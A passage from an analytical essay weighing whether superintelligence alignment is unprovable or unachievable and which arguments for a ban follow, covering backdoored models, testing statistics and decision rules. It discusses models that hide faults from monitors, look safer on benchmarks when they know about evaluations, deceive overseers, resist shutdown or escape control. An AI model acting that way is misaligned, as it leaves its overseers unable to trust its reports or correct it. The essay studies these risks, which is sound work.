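- The user must be able to specify a "canonical" source of clean models whose answers they would trust. The cleaned model then gives essentially the same answers as a model from that source.

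For a linear rule, the user picks two random points on a line through the input, runs the model on them and extrapolates from the outputs. The user repeats this and takes the median of the results. In the basic version, small errors can grow in proportion to the number of input variables, but the user gets answers they can trust without learning whether the original model had a backdoor.

These results show that a property can be achievable even if nobody can verify it. They give much less reason to think that an aligned superintelligence is achievable. Nobody has a simple mathematical rule for what people want, or a trusted superintelligence to use as the standard for one without a backdoor. Asking random questions also avoids a backdoor only because the backdoor affects few inputs. But a misaligned superintelligence might behave badly in every situation that gave it real power, and developers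 can't sample those situations safely.

The comparison is also imperfect in a more hopeful way, because the backdoors in the 2022 paper require a dishonest builder. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't hide a backdoor this well by changing only the labels of training examples. If training can teach the model a secret rule from labeled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it relied on a hard cryptographic problem.

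This is some reason to doubt that ordinary training would accidentally produce misalignment as well hidden as a cryptographic backdoor. But Kaneko's defender has labeled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and nobody has examples of inputs that would make a superintelligence seize power. A misaligned AI that helped build its successor could also tamper with the random numbers or the weights, as a dishonest company could.

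### Safe but not trusted

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines safety and trust separately. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". Trust is the assumption that the system is safe. A system can be safe without being trusted if people cannot establish its safety with the available tools, and people may trust an unsafe system because of incomplete evidence or a mistaken theory.

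Their main theorem is that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. They define an AGI as a system that can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The simplest version of the proof uses a program that runs its judge and does the opposite of what the judge predicts, the same construction that rules out any general test for alignment. Here the judge is a system A that judges whether programs always stop. The program G runs forever if A outputs that G always stops, and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

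If A is safe, it can't answer that G stops, because giving that answer would make it false. So A gives some other answer, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops. People can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so by this definition A is not an AGI.

The proof has to assume that A is trusted, because someone who doubts that A is safe can't use A's safety to show that G stops. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a safe AGI that nobody trusts. It is also a much weaker obstacle to a safe, trusted AGI than it sounds. A person asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" can't truthfully answer yes or no, but nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. A system could fail at puzzles about itself and still far exceed humans at nearly all tasks, which is all that superintelligence requires.

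A later version of the paper replaces "safety" with "accuracy", which is a better word because a system that never says anything false might still do terrible things.

### Misalignment is undecidable too

If an algorithm could always tell whether a program is misaligned, we could reverse its answers to tell whether the program is aligned. Rice's theorem rules out both algorithms, so undecidability alone favors neither side. A company could use the same theorem as its critics to argue that the government has no general way to tell whether the company's system is misaligned, and so no grounds for a ban.

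Pérez-Acle shows that the symmetry breaks down for some rules when we ask what evidence can confirm. He considers three:

- A program must never open the safe. Anyone who watches it open the safe has proof of a violation, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will.
- Every customer must eventually get an answer. A customer who is still waiting may get one at the next step, and an answer today is no guarantee for the next customer. Neither violations nor compliance can always be confirmed.
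- A published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and if one has fallen silent, an observer can't tell whether it has ended or is just slow. Again, neither side can always be confirmed.

His example for the first rule is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, so nobody could certify the program, even though it passed every test of up to a million steps.

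Alignment includes both prohibitions, such as the one against killing people, and duties, such as helping them. If a superintelligence killed everyone, it would break a prohibition, and that would prove it was misaligned, but too late for the proof to be useful. We can't infer from this how likely a superintelligence is to be misaligned.

Programs that nobody can certify may also be rare. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the programs that cause trouble are mostly deliberately constructed. But a superintelligence isn't a random program, and a misaligned one might have reasons to make itself hard to check.

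### From unachievable to unprovable

Unachievable alignment implies unprovable alignment only if "unachievable" has its strongest meaning, that no superintelligence could possibly be aligned. In that case, nobody could correctly prove that one was. But a regulator who knew that alignment was impossible would know that every superintelligence was misaligned without having to inspect any of them.

People could still believe they had shown a superintelligence to be aligned, because evidence can meet a standard weaker than proof and still mislead. If 1% of misaligned systems pass a test, about ten out of a thousand misaligned systems will pass. A safety case for one of those ten might look convincing.

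The weaker versions of unachievability don't make alignment unprovable. Aligned designs might be impossible to find but easy to recognize, like the combination to a 20-digit lock, which nobody could find by trying every possibility but anyone could check in seconds. A system might also be provably aligned today and drift later. And if alignment is unachievable only with present methods, future researchers may learn both to build an aligned system and to verify it.

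### How testing connects the two claims

In practice, the two claims are connected because developers use tests to decide which systems to keep and what to correct. If they can't tell aligned systems from misaligned ones, they may end up with a misaligned system even when an aligned one was available.

Suppose a company trains 1,000 candidate systems, 100 of which are aligned. All the aligned candidates pass its tests, and the company picks a system at random from those that pass. The chance that it picks an aligned one depends on how many of the 900 misaligned candidates also pass.

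| Misaligned candidates that pass | Number of them | Chance that a passing system is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 out of 109, or 92% |
| 20% | 180 | 100 out of 280, or 36% |
| All | 900 | 100 out of 1,000, or 10% |

More generally, if a is the share of candidates that are aligned and f is the share of misaligned ones that pass, the chance is

a / (a + (1 − a)f).

A test that falls far short of proof can therefore help a great deal. In the example, a test that only 1% of misaligned systems pass raises the chance that the company's system is aligned from 10% to 92%. This may still be far too low when a mistake could lead to extinction. To reach 99.9%, the company would need a test that only one in 9,000 misaligned systems passes. If all misaligned systems pass, the test is useless and the chance stays at 10%, so alignment is still possible but depends on luck.

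The share of candidate systems that are aligned matters as much as the accuracy of the test. If only one in 1,000 is aligned, a system that passes a test that 1% of misaligned systems also pass has only a 9% chance of being aligned. If 99% are aligned, a system has a 99% chance of being aligned without any testing. Nobody knows what this share would be for superintelligence, and much of the disagreement about how dangerous it would be to build one is about this share.

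Developers also try to correct the systems that fail. In the 20% case, 720 misaligned candidates fail. Suppose the company retrains them until they pass. If this makes nine out of ten of them aligned and teaches the rest to hide their faults, 748 of the 1,000 candidates will be aligned. If it teaches all of them to hide their faults, only the original 100 will be aligned. Both outcomes look the same to the company because every candidate passes.

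Some research suggests that hiding is a real danger. Großmann cites studies in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning encouraged it to conceal misbehavior. He also cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests a model that knows about evaluations can look safer than it is.

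Instead of testing systems to find an aligned one, a company could follow the proposal of Melo and colleagues and build one using only parts and operations it has proved safe. It would then get the system and the proof together. But the proof may not hold if people use the system differently. Melo and colleagues warn that a language model guaranteed to stop and give acceptable answers may lose that guarantee when someone runs it in a loop as an agent. The agent might never stop, and only its single answers have been judged acceptable. Limiting the agent to a fixed number of steps would make it possible to check its alignment again, but would also limit what it can do.

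Developers might also have a method that reliably produces aligned systems but be unable to show that it does. The honest company in the loan example was in roughly this position. If most systems trained by some method turn out aligned, a company could build an aligned system without a proof or a good test.

### Two arguments that move between the claims

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) moves from the claim that alignment is unprovable to the claim that it is unachievable. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Truthful answers in tests before that date fit both rules. The date has passed, but any future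 date would work as well, and for any set of tests there are infinitely many rules of the second kind. Arvan concludes that nobody can ever know which rule a model has learned, and that safe, interpretable, aligned models "can never be achieved".

The last step doesn't follow. One of the two rules in the example is to tell humans the truth, and the model may well have learned that one. If so, it is honest even though no test could confirm it.

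Misaligned rules could vastly outnumber aligned ones without being more likely to result from training. The same applies to the argument that most possible goals are bad. Suppose the honest rule has a probability of 1/2 and the misaligned rules have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. There are infinitely many misaligned rules, but together they are only as likely as the honest one.

The choice of training examples can also change which rule a system learns. In one experiment, an AI played a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of to the coin. Researchers fixed this by moving the coin in just a few percent of the training games, even though infinitely many unwanted rules still fitted the training data.

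Arvan's argument also applies to people, since a friend who has always been honest might be planning to start lying next January. Arvan partly accepts this comparison. He thinks people can get "adequately aligned" behavior from AI the same way they get it from one another, through police, the military and social incentives. That would be a kind of alignment, though it is closer to control, and it's doubtful that police could deter a superintelligence.

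He does have a stronger point than the one about dates. A misaligned system trying to succeed would have a good reason to behave well until it had power, but no particular reason to wait for January 1. If misaligned systems reason this way, nearly all of them will pass the tests, as in the last row of the table. That would be very bad for anyone who relies on testing, but it wouldn't change how many systems are aligned.

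Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. He writes that he does not consider every alignment problem unsolvable, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. But he argues that alignment "cannot be reliably guaranteed" across open-ended conditions. By calling alignment unsolvable, he therefore mostly means that nobody can guarantee it, which is a version of the unprovability claim.

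Großmann's evidence about building aligned systems includes research showing that optimizing an imperfect stand-in for what people want can first improve the real result and then make it worse. He also argues that useful and harmful abilities can overlap. For example, a model might have information about a secret flaw in widely used security software. If it writes a chat program and uses an unusual workaround to avoid the flawed part, the workaround shows attackers where the flaw is. Any system that has to be both useful and harmless faces this problem, but Großmann concludes only that preventing such leaks without limiting the model's usefulness may be difficult.

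He also argues that very rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. This is a good reason to demand a very low failure rate, but no reason to think that such a rate is unattainable. His claim that alignment isn't sufficient is also separate, because it concerns what happens when many AI systems, each of them aligned, interact with one another and with human institutions.

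The ambiguity in "solvable" matters for a ban. Großmann criticizes MIRI for wanting to halt AI development until the alignment problem is solved, as if people could solve it once and for all. If solving it means guaranteeing alignment under all conditions, and he is right that nobody can, the halt would never end, even if aligned systems turned out to be easy to build.

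## Three arguments for prohibition and the premises each needs

The claims that alignment is unprovable or unachievable don't justify a ban by themselves, because they describe what people can know or what machines can be, not what people should be allowed to do. Supporters of a ban also need a premise about how bad a misaligned superintelligence would be, and sometimes one about which risks people have a right to take. They make three main arguments.

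The argument from unachievability:

1. No superintelligence can be aligned.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic.
3. Therefore, nobody may build one.

The argument from unprovability:

1. Nobody can show that a superintelligence is aligned.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic.
3. Nobody may build a possibly catastrophic system without first showing that it is safe.
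4. Therefore, nobody may build a superintelligence.

The argument from likelihood:

1. A superintelligence built with present methods would probably be misaligned.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic.
3. Therefore, nobody may build one now.

The argument from unprovability fails without the demonstration requirement, the rule that nobody may build a possibly catastrophic system without first showing that it is safe. Nobody can show that a particular newborn won't become a dictator who kills millions, which would be catastrophic. We still don't conclude that people should stop having children, because very few children become dictators and we don't apply the demonstration requirement to babies. Similarly, a superintelligence whose alignment nobody can show might have a 99.9% chance of being aligned or a 0.1% chance, and the argument's first two premises are true either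 way.

The other two arguments don't need the demonstration requirement, because they rest on the much stronger factual claim that a catastrophe is certain or likely, not just that nobody has ruled it out. Their supporters have to defend that claim. They also assume that people shouldn't do things that will certainly or probably cause a catastrophe, but few would dispute that. If nobody had any idea how likely misalignment was, the argument from likelihood would fail, but the argument from unprovability would be just as strong.

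### If alignment is impossible

Yampolskiy comes closest to making the argument from unachievability. SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), an article supplied by the publisher of his book on uncontrollable AI, quotes him as saying that people won't find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible". His reason is that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones.

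Yampolskiy's claim is about control, and a system that nobody controls may still be aligned. Even if he is right, to argue that such a system would be catastrophic he also needs the premise that nobody could build one that was helpful and stayed that way.

His policy advice has become stricter. In 2024 he suggested considering limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI, and wanted more money for safety research. In December 2025 he gave evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published it in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He advised people never to create an advanced superintelligence and asked the government to ban the development of "unrestricted general superintelligence", together with other countries if possible. He would still allow narrow systems, such as those that predict how proteins fold. He thinks regulators could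 partly tell the two apart by their training data, since a general system needs nearly all available data and one built for biology might need only DNA.

Yampolskiy also told the committee that research could restart if people ever found that they could control superintelligence indefinitely. If no safe design is possible, nobody will ever meet that condition, so it makes sense only as a precaution in case he is wrong. But experts could decide that the condition has been met when it hasn't. Suppose Yampolskiy is 99% sure that control is impossible, and that a panel of experts would wrongly approve a superintelligence 5% of the time if control is impossible and rightly approve one 90% of the time if it is possible. The panel would then have about a 5% chance of lifting the ban by mistake and a 0.9% chance of lifting it correctly. If it did lift the ban, it would have about an 85% chance of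 being wrong. Someone that confident should want either a permanent ban or a much more accurate panel.

In September 2026, Senator Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The argument from unachievability would justify the permanent ban. However, Axios explains the timing by citing companies' admissions that they may not be able to control their increasingly powerful models. That claim is much weaker than impossibility, and by itself it supports only a ban that could end.

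The philosopher and policy lawyer Tam Hunt makes a version of the argument in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece that draws on Yampolskiy's work. He says the alignment problem has no solution, because any safety measure will work only with some probability and a superintelligence will exploit any hole, however small. He therefore thinks work on safer AI mostly helps companies keep going, by letting everyone believe that somebody will find a solution in time. But a system that searches for holes in its safety measures is presumably misaligned already. Hunt's reasoning may show that people couldn't contain such a system, but it doesn't show that they couldn't build a superintelligence with no wish to escape.

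Hunt wants a worldwide pause on frontier AI development while people debate what to do. If there is no solution, a pause is too short unless the debate ends in a permanent ban.

Hunt also reports a friendly disagreement with Yampolskiy, who thought that safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. On these numbers, neither man thinks alignment is strictly impossible, but a ban doesn't require it to be. If a superintelligence has a 98% chance of being misaligned and killing everyone, the argument from likelihood is already enough to forbid it. Ruling out the last 2% would matter mainly for how long the ban should last, because better methods can improve the odds only if alignment is possible.

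A single aligned design would defeat the argument from unachievability, as would a convincing reason to think that one exists and that people could build it. If aligned designs turned out to be possible but extremely hard to find, supporters of the ban could still defend it by switching to the argument from likelihood and accepting that the ban might one day end.

### If nobody can show that a system is aligned

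Hunt had already made the argument from unprovability with Yampolskiy in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They write that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. People can't do this reliably even with today's AI. They conclude that companies should have to show that their products are safe, and that "only probabilistic confidence" is unacceptable when so much is at stake. They also make the argument from unachievability, since they say the control problem has no solution. Like Hunt's later piece, the essay ends by calling for a pause.

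Even an unpredictable system can provably stay within certain bounds, so people may not need to predict its every choice. Hunt and Yampolskiy's standard of evidence is a bigger problem. They say that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs and ordinary software. If that level of confidence isn't enough for superintelligence, even a formal proof of alignment wouldn't meet their standard.

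Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, make a more careful argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The host of the Center for AI Policy podcast, who interviewed Michael Cohen about the proposal, defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer the plans it expects to do more for a given goal over a long period.

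They are most worried about agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to act in ways that earn a reward. According to Cohen, a very advanced agent of this kind would probably be extremely good at maximizing its reward. To maximize it fully, the agent would have to remove anything that might interrupt the reward, including people. It would therefore have a strong incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it got the chance.

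Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal this, since an agent could recognize a test and behave well. Cohen warns that researchers could spend years publishing hundreds of papers in which fake opportunities to escape fool the most advanced agents of the day, without learning what the first agent that isn't fooled would do.

Cohen does not think that alignment is impossible. He says that some long-term planning agents would "in theory" be "not only benign but magnificent", and that it would be invalid to infer disaster directly from the definition of such agents. His case for a ban rests on the premises that people don't know how to build the good ones and that nobody should be allowed to try until someone knows how to do it safely. The second premise applies the demonstration requirement to building a system, not just to selling it.

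He accepts that the rule would also stop some safe agents, and he doubts that anyone could define the dangerous ones very precisely. To spare some of the safe ones, he would exempt systems trained with too little computing power to be a threat. He would also exempt systems that only imitate people, because he thinks even a perfect imitator would do nothing radically superhuman.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) cites Cohen and colleagues as arguing that nobody should ever develop AI agents with certain capabilities. But in the interview Cohen describes a temporary ban. He says governments should relax or change the rule once science has improved enough for people to be confident that an agent is safe, though he doesn't say how long the ban might last.

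It also wouldn't necessarily cover every superintelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) objects mainly to systems that pursue goals in the world. It proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without trying to achieve anything. Scientists could use this system in their research, and developers could use it to check an agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. It might eventually help people build a superintelligence more safely. The paper calls Scientist AI safe by design, but if the system were powerful enough to be dangerous, the demonstration requirement would still apply, and its developers would have to show that training hadn't given it goals.

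### Which standard of evidence

The argument from unprovability works only if a single standard of evidence is both too high for anyone to meet for a superintelligence and reasonable enough that a government may demand it. Raising the standard makes the first condition easier to satisfy and the second harder.

| What developers must provide | Could they provide it for a superintelligence? | Is it reasonable to demand? |
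|---|---|---|
| Complete certainty | No | No, because nobody has it about anything they build |
| A formal proof that covers the real world | No, because the model behind the proof may be wrong | Hard to defend, since aircraft and reactors have no such proof |
| Several independent lines of strong evidence | Not with present methods, and nobody knows about future ones | Many people would say yes |
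| Good behavior in tests | Probably | It's too little, because a misaligned system could pass |

Supporters can easily go wrong by using a theorem about formal proof to show that nobody can meet the requirement, and then defending the requirement as ordinary caution, which doesn't call for formal proof. The argument is most convincing when the requirement is for strong evidence rather than proof, but then its first premise is a claim about the current state of research, not a mathematical result.

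A developer could defeat the argument by showing, to the required standard, that a particular superintelligence is aligned or would be harmless even if it weren't. Someone could also reject the requirement to show this, for example because, while everyone waited for the evidence, people would die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

### When a temporary ban can't end

A ban that lasts "until someone shows that superintelligence is safe" is permanent if nobody can ever show this, even in principle, although the wording makes it sound temporary.

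How long the ban lasts therefore depends on why nobody can show that a superintelligence is aligned. Research could end the ban if the science is immature, as Cohen says, but no discovery could end it if certainty is unattainable, as Hunt and Yampolskiy say. A stronger argument for unprovability thus weakens the claim that the ban is temporary.

A condition for lifting the prohibition can also be impossible to meet even if it doesn't require certainty. Suppose the law requires a risk of catastrophe below one in a million, but nobody can get the chance of a serious mistake in a safety argument below one in 10,000. If such a mistake would lead to catastrophe one time in ten, the risk can't fall below one in 100,000. The law would then forbid superintelligence forever, even though its threshold looks attainable.

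In a Future of Life Institute press release, Stuart Russell described the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That description is fair only if developers could one day provide such measures. Otherwise, the statement is a ban in the usual sense, whatever its supporters intended.

A permanent ban might deprive people of an aligned superintelligence forever if alignment is possible but unprovable, but not if alignment is impossible. This loss could occur even if most of the systems that companies would have built were aligned. Someone who supports a permanent ban because alignment is unprovable has to think the loss is worth accepting.

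A legislature can repeal even a permanent ban, so in practice the two kinds of ban differ partly in who has to act. A developer with good enough evidence may go ahead under a conditional ban, but must first persuade legislators to change the law if the ban is permanent.

### If misalignment is likely

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for prohibition without the demonstration requirement. They don't ask for proof, and they write on the If Anyone Builds It website that they approve of society taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car that they want stopped because it is heading for a cliff, not because its seat belts and airbags are faulty.

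MIRI makes the same case in *The Problem*, where its research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively. MIRI expects misalignment because training rewards behavior and doesn't directly give a system the goals its developers have in mind. It compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which used to help them survive, and then they invented junk food. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would similarly pursue things that were correlated with reward during training, and that these would no longer match what people want once it had many more options.

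The argument from likelihood relies on this forecast, so evidence that the forecast is wrong would defeat it, such as a finding that present methods usually produce aligned systems and keep doing so as the systems become far more capable. Critics could also defeat the argument by showing that nobody can estimate the odds of misalignment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* partly supports this second objection by arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident.

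The argument also depends on the word "probably". If better methods reduced the chance of misalignment from 90% to 20%, the argument would fail as stated, because a superintelligence would probably be aligned. Few supporters of a ban would give up then, since a 20% risk of killing eight billion people still amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths. They could replace "would probably be misaligned" with "would have at least a 20% chance of being misaligned", or 1%, or one in a million. But each lower number requires a stricter rule about which risks people may take. The strictest rule, which forbids any risk that nobody has ruled out, is the demonstration requirement.

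This argument supports a ban for as long as its forecast remains true. MIRI says in one place that progress toward superintelligence has to stop until people can make such a system alignable, and in another that nobody should build one at least until there is a scientific consensus that this can be done without destroying humanity. One condition could be met without the other, because good methods might exist for years before scientists agreed about them, or scientists might agree and be wrong. A government can't directly observe whether alignment has become feasible, so in practice it would have to rely on evidence or agreement. Even people who don't need the demonstration requirement to start a ban may therefore need a version of it to decide when to end one.

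### Would misalignment be catastrophic?

All three arguments assume that a misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic. MIRI divides this premise into two claims: that such a system would have reason to do things that wipe out humanity, and that it would be able to do them.

A superintelligence would have reason to kill everyone because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals. People need land, water and sunlight that it could use for something else, and they might build a second superintelligence that competes with it. It might also kill everyone as a side effect. MIRI gives the example of machinery that copies itself so fast that its waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months.

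As for ability, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than people. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI acknowledges that experiments would slow them down, but they would still be a formidable opponent.

Some people hope that a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to trade with us, since even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. The reply seems right for a system that doesn't care about people at all, because it would keep them around only as long as they were the most efficient way to get something done.

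Many misaligned systems would not be catastrophic. If alignment means having the goals and conduct that people want, then a system that flatters its users a little too much is misaligned, and so is one that would use the whole planet for computer chips. The premise that misalignment would be catastrophic is plausible for the second system but not the first.

A superintelligence that got people's priorities slightly wrong might be almost as good as a perfect one, but one that missed something essential could be a disaster. Suppose people care equally about two things, and their welfare is the share of resources spent on one multiplied by the share spent on the other. The best division is half and half, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An AI that gives the first thing slightly too much weight might spend 55% on it and 45% on the other, giving 0.2475, which is 99% of the best result. An AI that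 leaves out the second thing will spend nothing on it, and welfare falls to zero, however many resources there are.

People who expect small errors to be catastrophic usually have omissions in mind. MIRI warns that a superintelligence with only some of our goals could trample on the others, and Bengio and colleagues write that a very capable system could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. Yampolskiy goes further in *On Controllability of AI*, writing that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when a system could threaten humanity's existence. That is true of the outcome, since humanity either survives or doesn't, but a system can be imperfect in many ways that wouldn't kill anyone.

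This is a particular problem for the argument from unachievability. It is fairly easy to argue that no superintelligence could be perfectly aligned, for example because people disagree about values. But imperfect alignment isn't always catastrophic, so the argument needs a much stronger first premise, that no superintelligence could be aligned well enough to avoid a catastrophe. The argument is invalid if its first premise rules out only perfect alignment and its second is that severe misalignment would be catastrophic.

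Alignment doesn't guarantee safety either, because a superintelligence that faithfully served a dictator would have exactly the goals its makers wanted. Hunt says in Scientific American that people using advanced AI maliciously are a more likely near-term danger than AI acting on its own. None of the three arguments covers this danger, although a ban on superintelligence would reduce it.

A badly misaligned system might still do little harm if people could control it. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. In two, extremely powerful AI never arrives, either because of technical barriers or because people ban the research. In the other two it does arrive, but either its goals are harmless or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. In a reply to their critics, however, Cappelen and colleagues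 doubt that people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than humans. They also consider possible failures of alignment over thousands of years, so safety measures that work for a decade may not be enough.

MIRI's objection to control is that a misaligned superintelligence could be safe or useful, but not both. Developers could bury it deep underground with no connection to anyone, but then it couldn't change the world, which is what they are building it to do.

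Cohen has proposed a design between these extremes, in which an agent works with one person in a sealed room. The work is divided into episodes, and the agent's only goal is the reward it gets during the current one. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. Anything the agent has said can affect the outside world only after the episode ends, so the agent would gain no reward by trying to take over the world, even if it had a workable plan.

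Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for many purposes because it couldn't interact quickly with the rest of the economy. The design also depends on training to give the agent exactly this short-sighted goal, and if people can't verify an agent's goals in general, they may not be able to verify this one. Even so, the design shows that a system could be useful without sharing people's values.

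Even if an AI would have reason to resist being shut down, it also doesn't follow that people would fail to shut it down, with catastrophic results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading arguments about shutdown support the claim about catastrophe. It concludes that a clearer view of the problem may weaken traditional arguments for existential risk, though it finds that some proposed technical solutions make AI considerably less useful.

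Supporters of a ban can respond by including control in their premises. The premise of the argument from unachievability would then be that no superintelligence can be aligned or controlled, and that of the argument from unprovability would be that nobody can show that a superintelligence is aligned or controlled. In the argument from likelihood, if a superintelligence has a 90% chance of being misaligned, and people have a 50% chance of keeping a misaligned one under control, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 45%. Most people would still think that far too high, but a catastrophe would no longer be the probable outcome, so supporters would have to say how large a risk justifies a ban.

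## How decision rules treat a system that might be aligned

How large a risk justifies a ban depends partly on what people would gain from an aligned superintelligence and lose from a misaligned one. Let p be the probability that a proposed system is aligned, B the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't, with both measured relative to not building it.

| | Aligned (probability p) | Misaligned (probability 1 − p) |
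|---|---|---|
| Build | B | −L |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 |

To keep things simple, the table treats every misaligned system as equally bad and assumes that one decision-maker chooses for everyone.

### Expected value

The most common rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Building has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when p is greater than

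p* = L / (B + L).

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, p* is 50%. It rises to 83% if the loss is five times the gain, and to 99.9% if the loss is 999 times the gain.

We can also infer how someone must value the outcomes from the risk they would accept. Scher and colleagues write that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. By expected value, that is true only if L is more than nine times B. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a risk of up to 2%, which implies that L is 49 times B. According to Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Aaronson's reason is that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

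If alignment is impossible, p is zero and building is a mistake however large B is. Not building is then better in every situation that could arise, so it dominates building, and decision theorists agree that people shouldn't choose a dominated option. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says that the hard part of deciding under uncertainty is choosing when no option dominates. Anyone who thinks alignment is possible but unprovable faces that kind of choice. Weaker versions of unachievability, such as the claim that present methods will almost certainly fail, make p small instead of zero, so the size of B still matters.

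Unprovability limits how much evidence can change p, but it doesn't determine p. Suppose the loss is five times the gain, and the best available evidence can only triple the odds that a system is aligned. Someone who starts at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, ends at 7 to 1, or 87.5%, and should build. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 75% and shouldn't. If misaligned systems pass every test as often as aligned ones do, the evidence changes neither person's estimate, but someone who started at 90% should still build. So building a system that nobody can show to be aligned can have positive expected value. People who want to justify a ban by unprovability need either a reason to think p is low or a different decision rule.

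Expected value also gives strange results when the stakes are enormous. A one in a million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, or 10 billion if we add the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, by one of Nick Bostrom's conservative estimates. Häggström takes such figures seriously but doesn't think they settle the matter, because they multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. The same calculation could count against crossing the street, which has some minuscule chance of starting a chain of events that ends civilization.

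### Maximin

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building is −L and the worst outcome of not building is zero, so maximin forbids building whether p is 1% or 99.9999%.

Maximin prohibits building a superintelligence if nobody can rule out that it is misaligned, so supporters of a prohibition only have to show that a catastrophe is possible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes models in which catastrophe remains possible under a wide class of alignment tests, but its probability depends on assumptions that the models don't supply. That result is enough for maximin, but an expected-value calculation also needs the probability.

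The usual objection to maximin is that nobody could live by it. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Because the flight might crash, maximin requires them to take the bad job, however unlikely a crash is.

For maximin to forbid superintelligence, misalignment must also be worse than anything that could happen without superintelligence. If a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill everyone, both options have extinction as their worst outcome, and maximin doesn't favor either. The table doesn't show this because its zero stands for the average future without superintelligence, not the worst one.

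The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off. But Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, finds it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are improbable, but so bad that preventing them is worth the cost anyway.
- Extreme outcomes are much less rare than they would be under an ordinary bell curve.
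- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives the same answer as maximin, so maximin is unnecessary. The last condition, known as Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, matters most here. In a later paper, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein suggests that some of the problems raised by AI may involve this kind of uncertainty.

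The philosopher John Rawls set out a stricter test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought maximin made sense when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gaining more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes of the other options. Extinction is such an outcome, and many people would say nobody has a sound basis for estimating p. The condition about gains is the most doubtful. A healthy person with a good life might not care much about what superintelligence could add to it, but someone dying of cancer probably would.

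### Minimax regret

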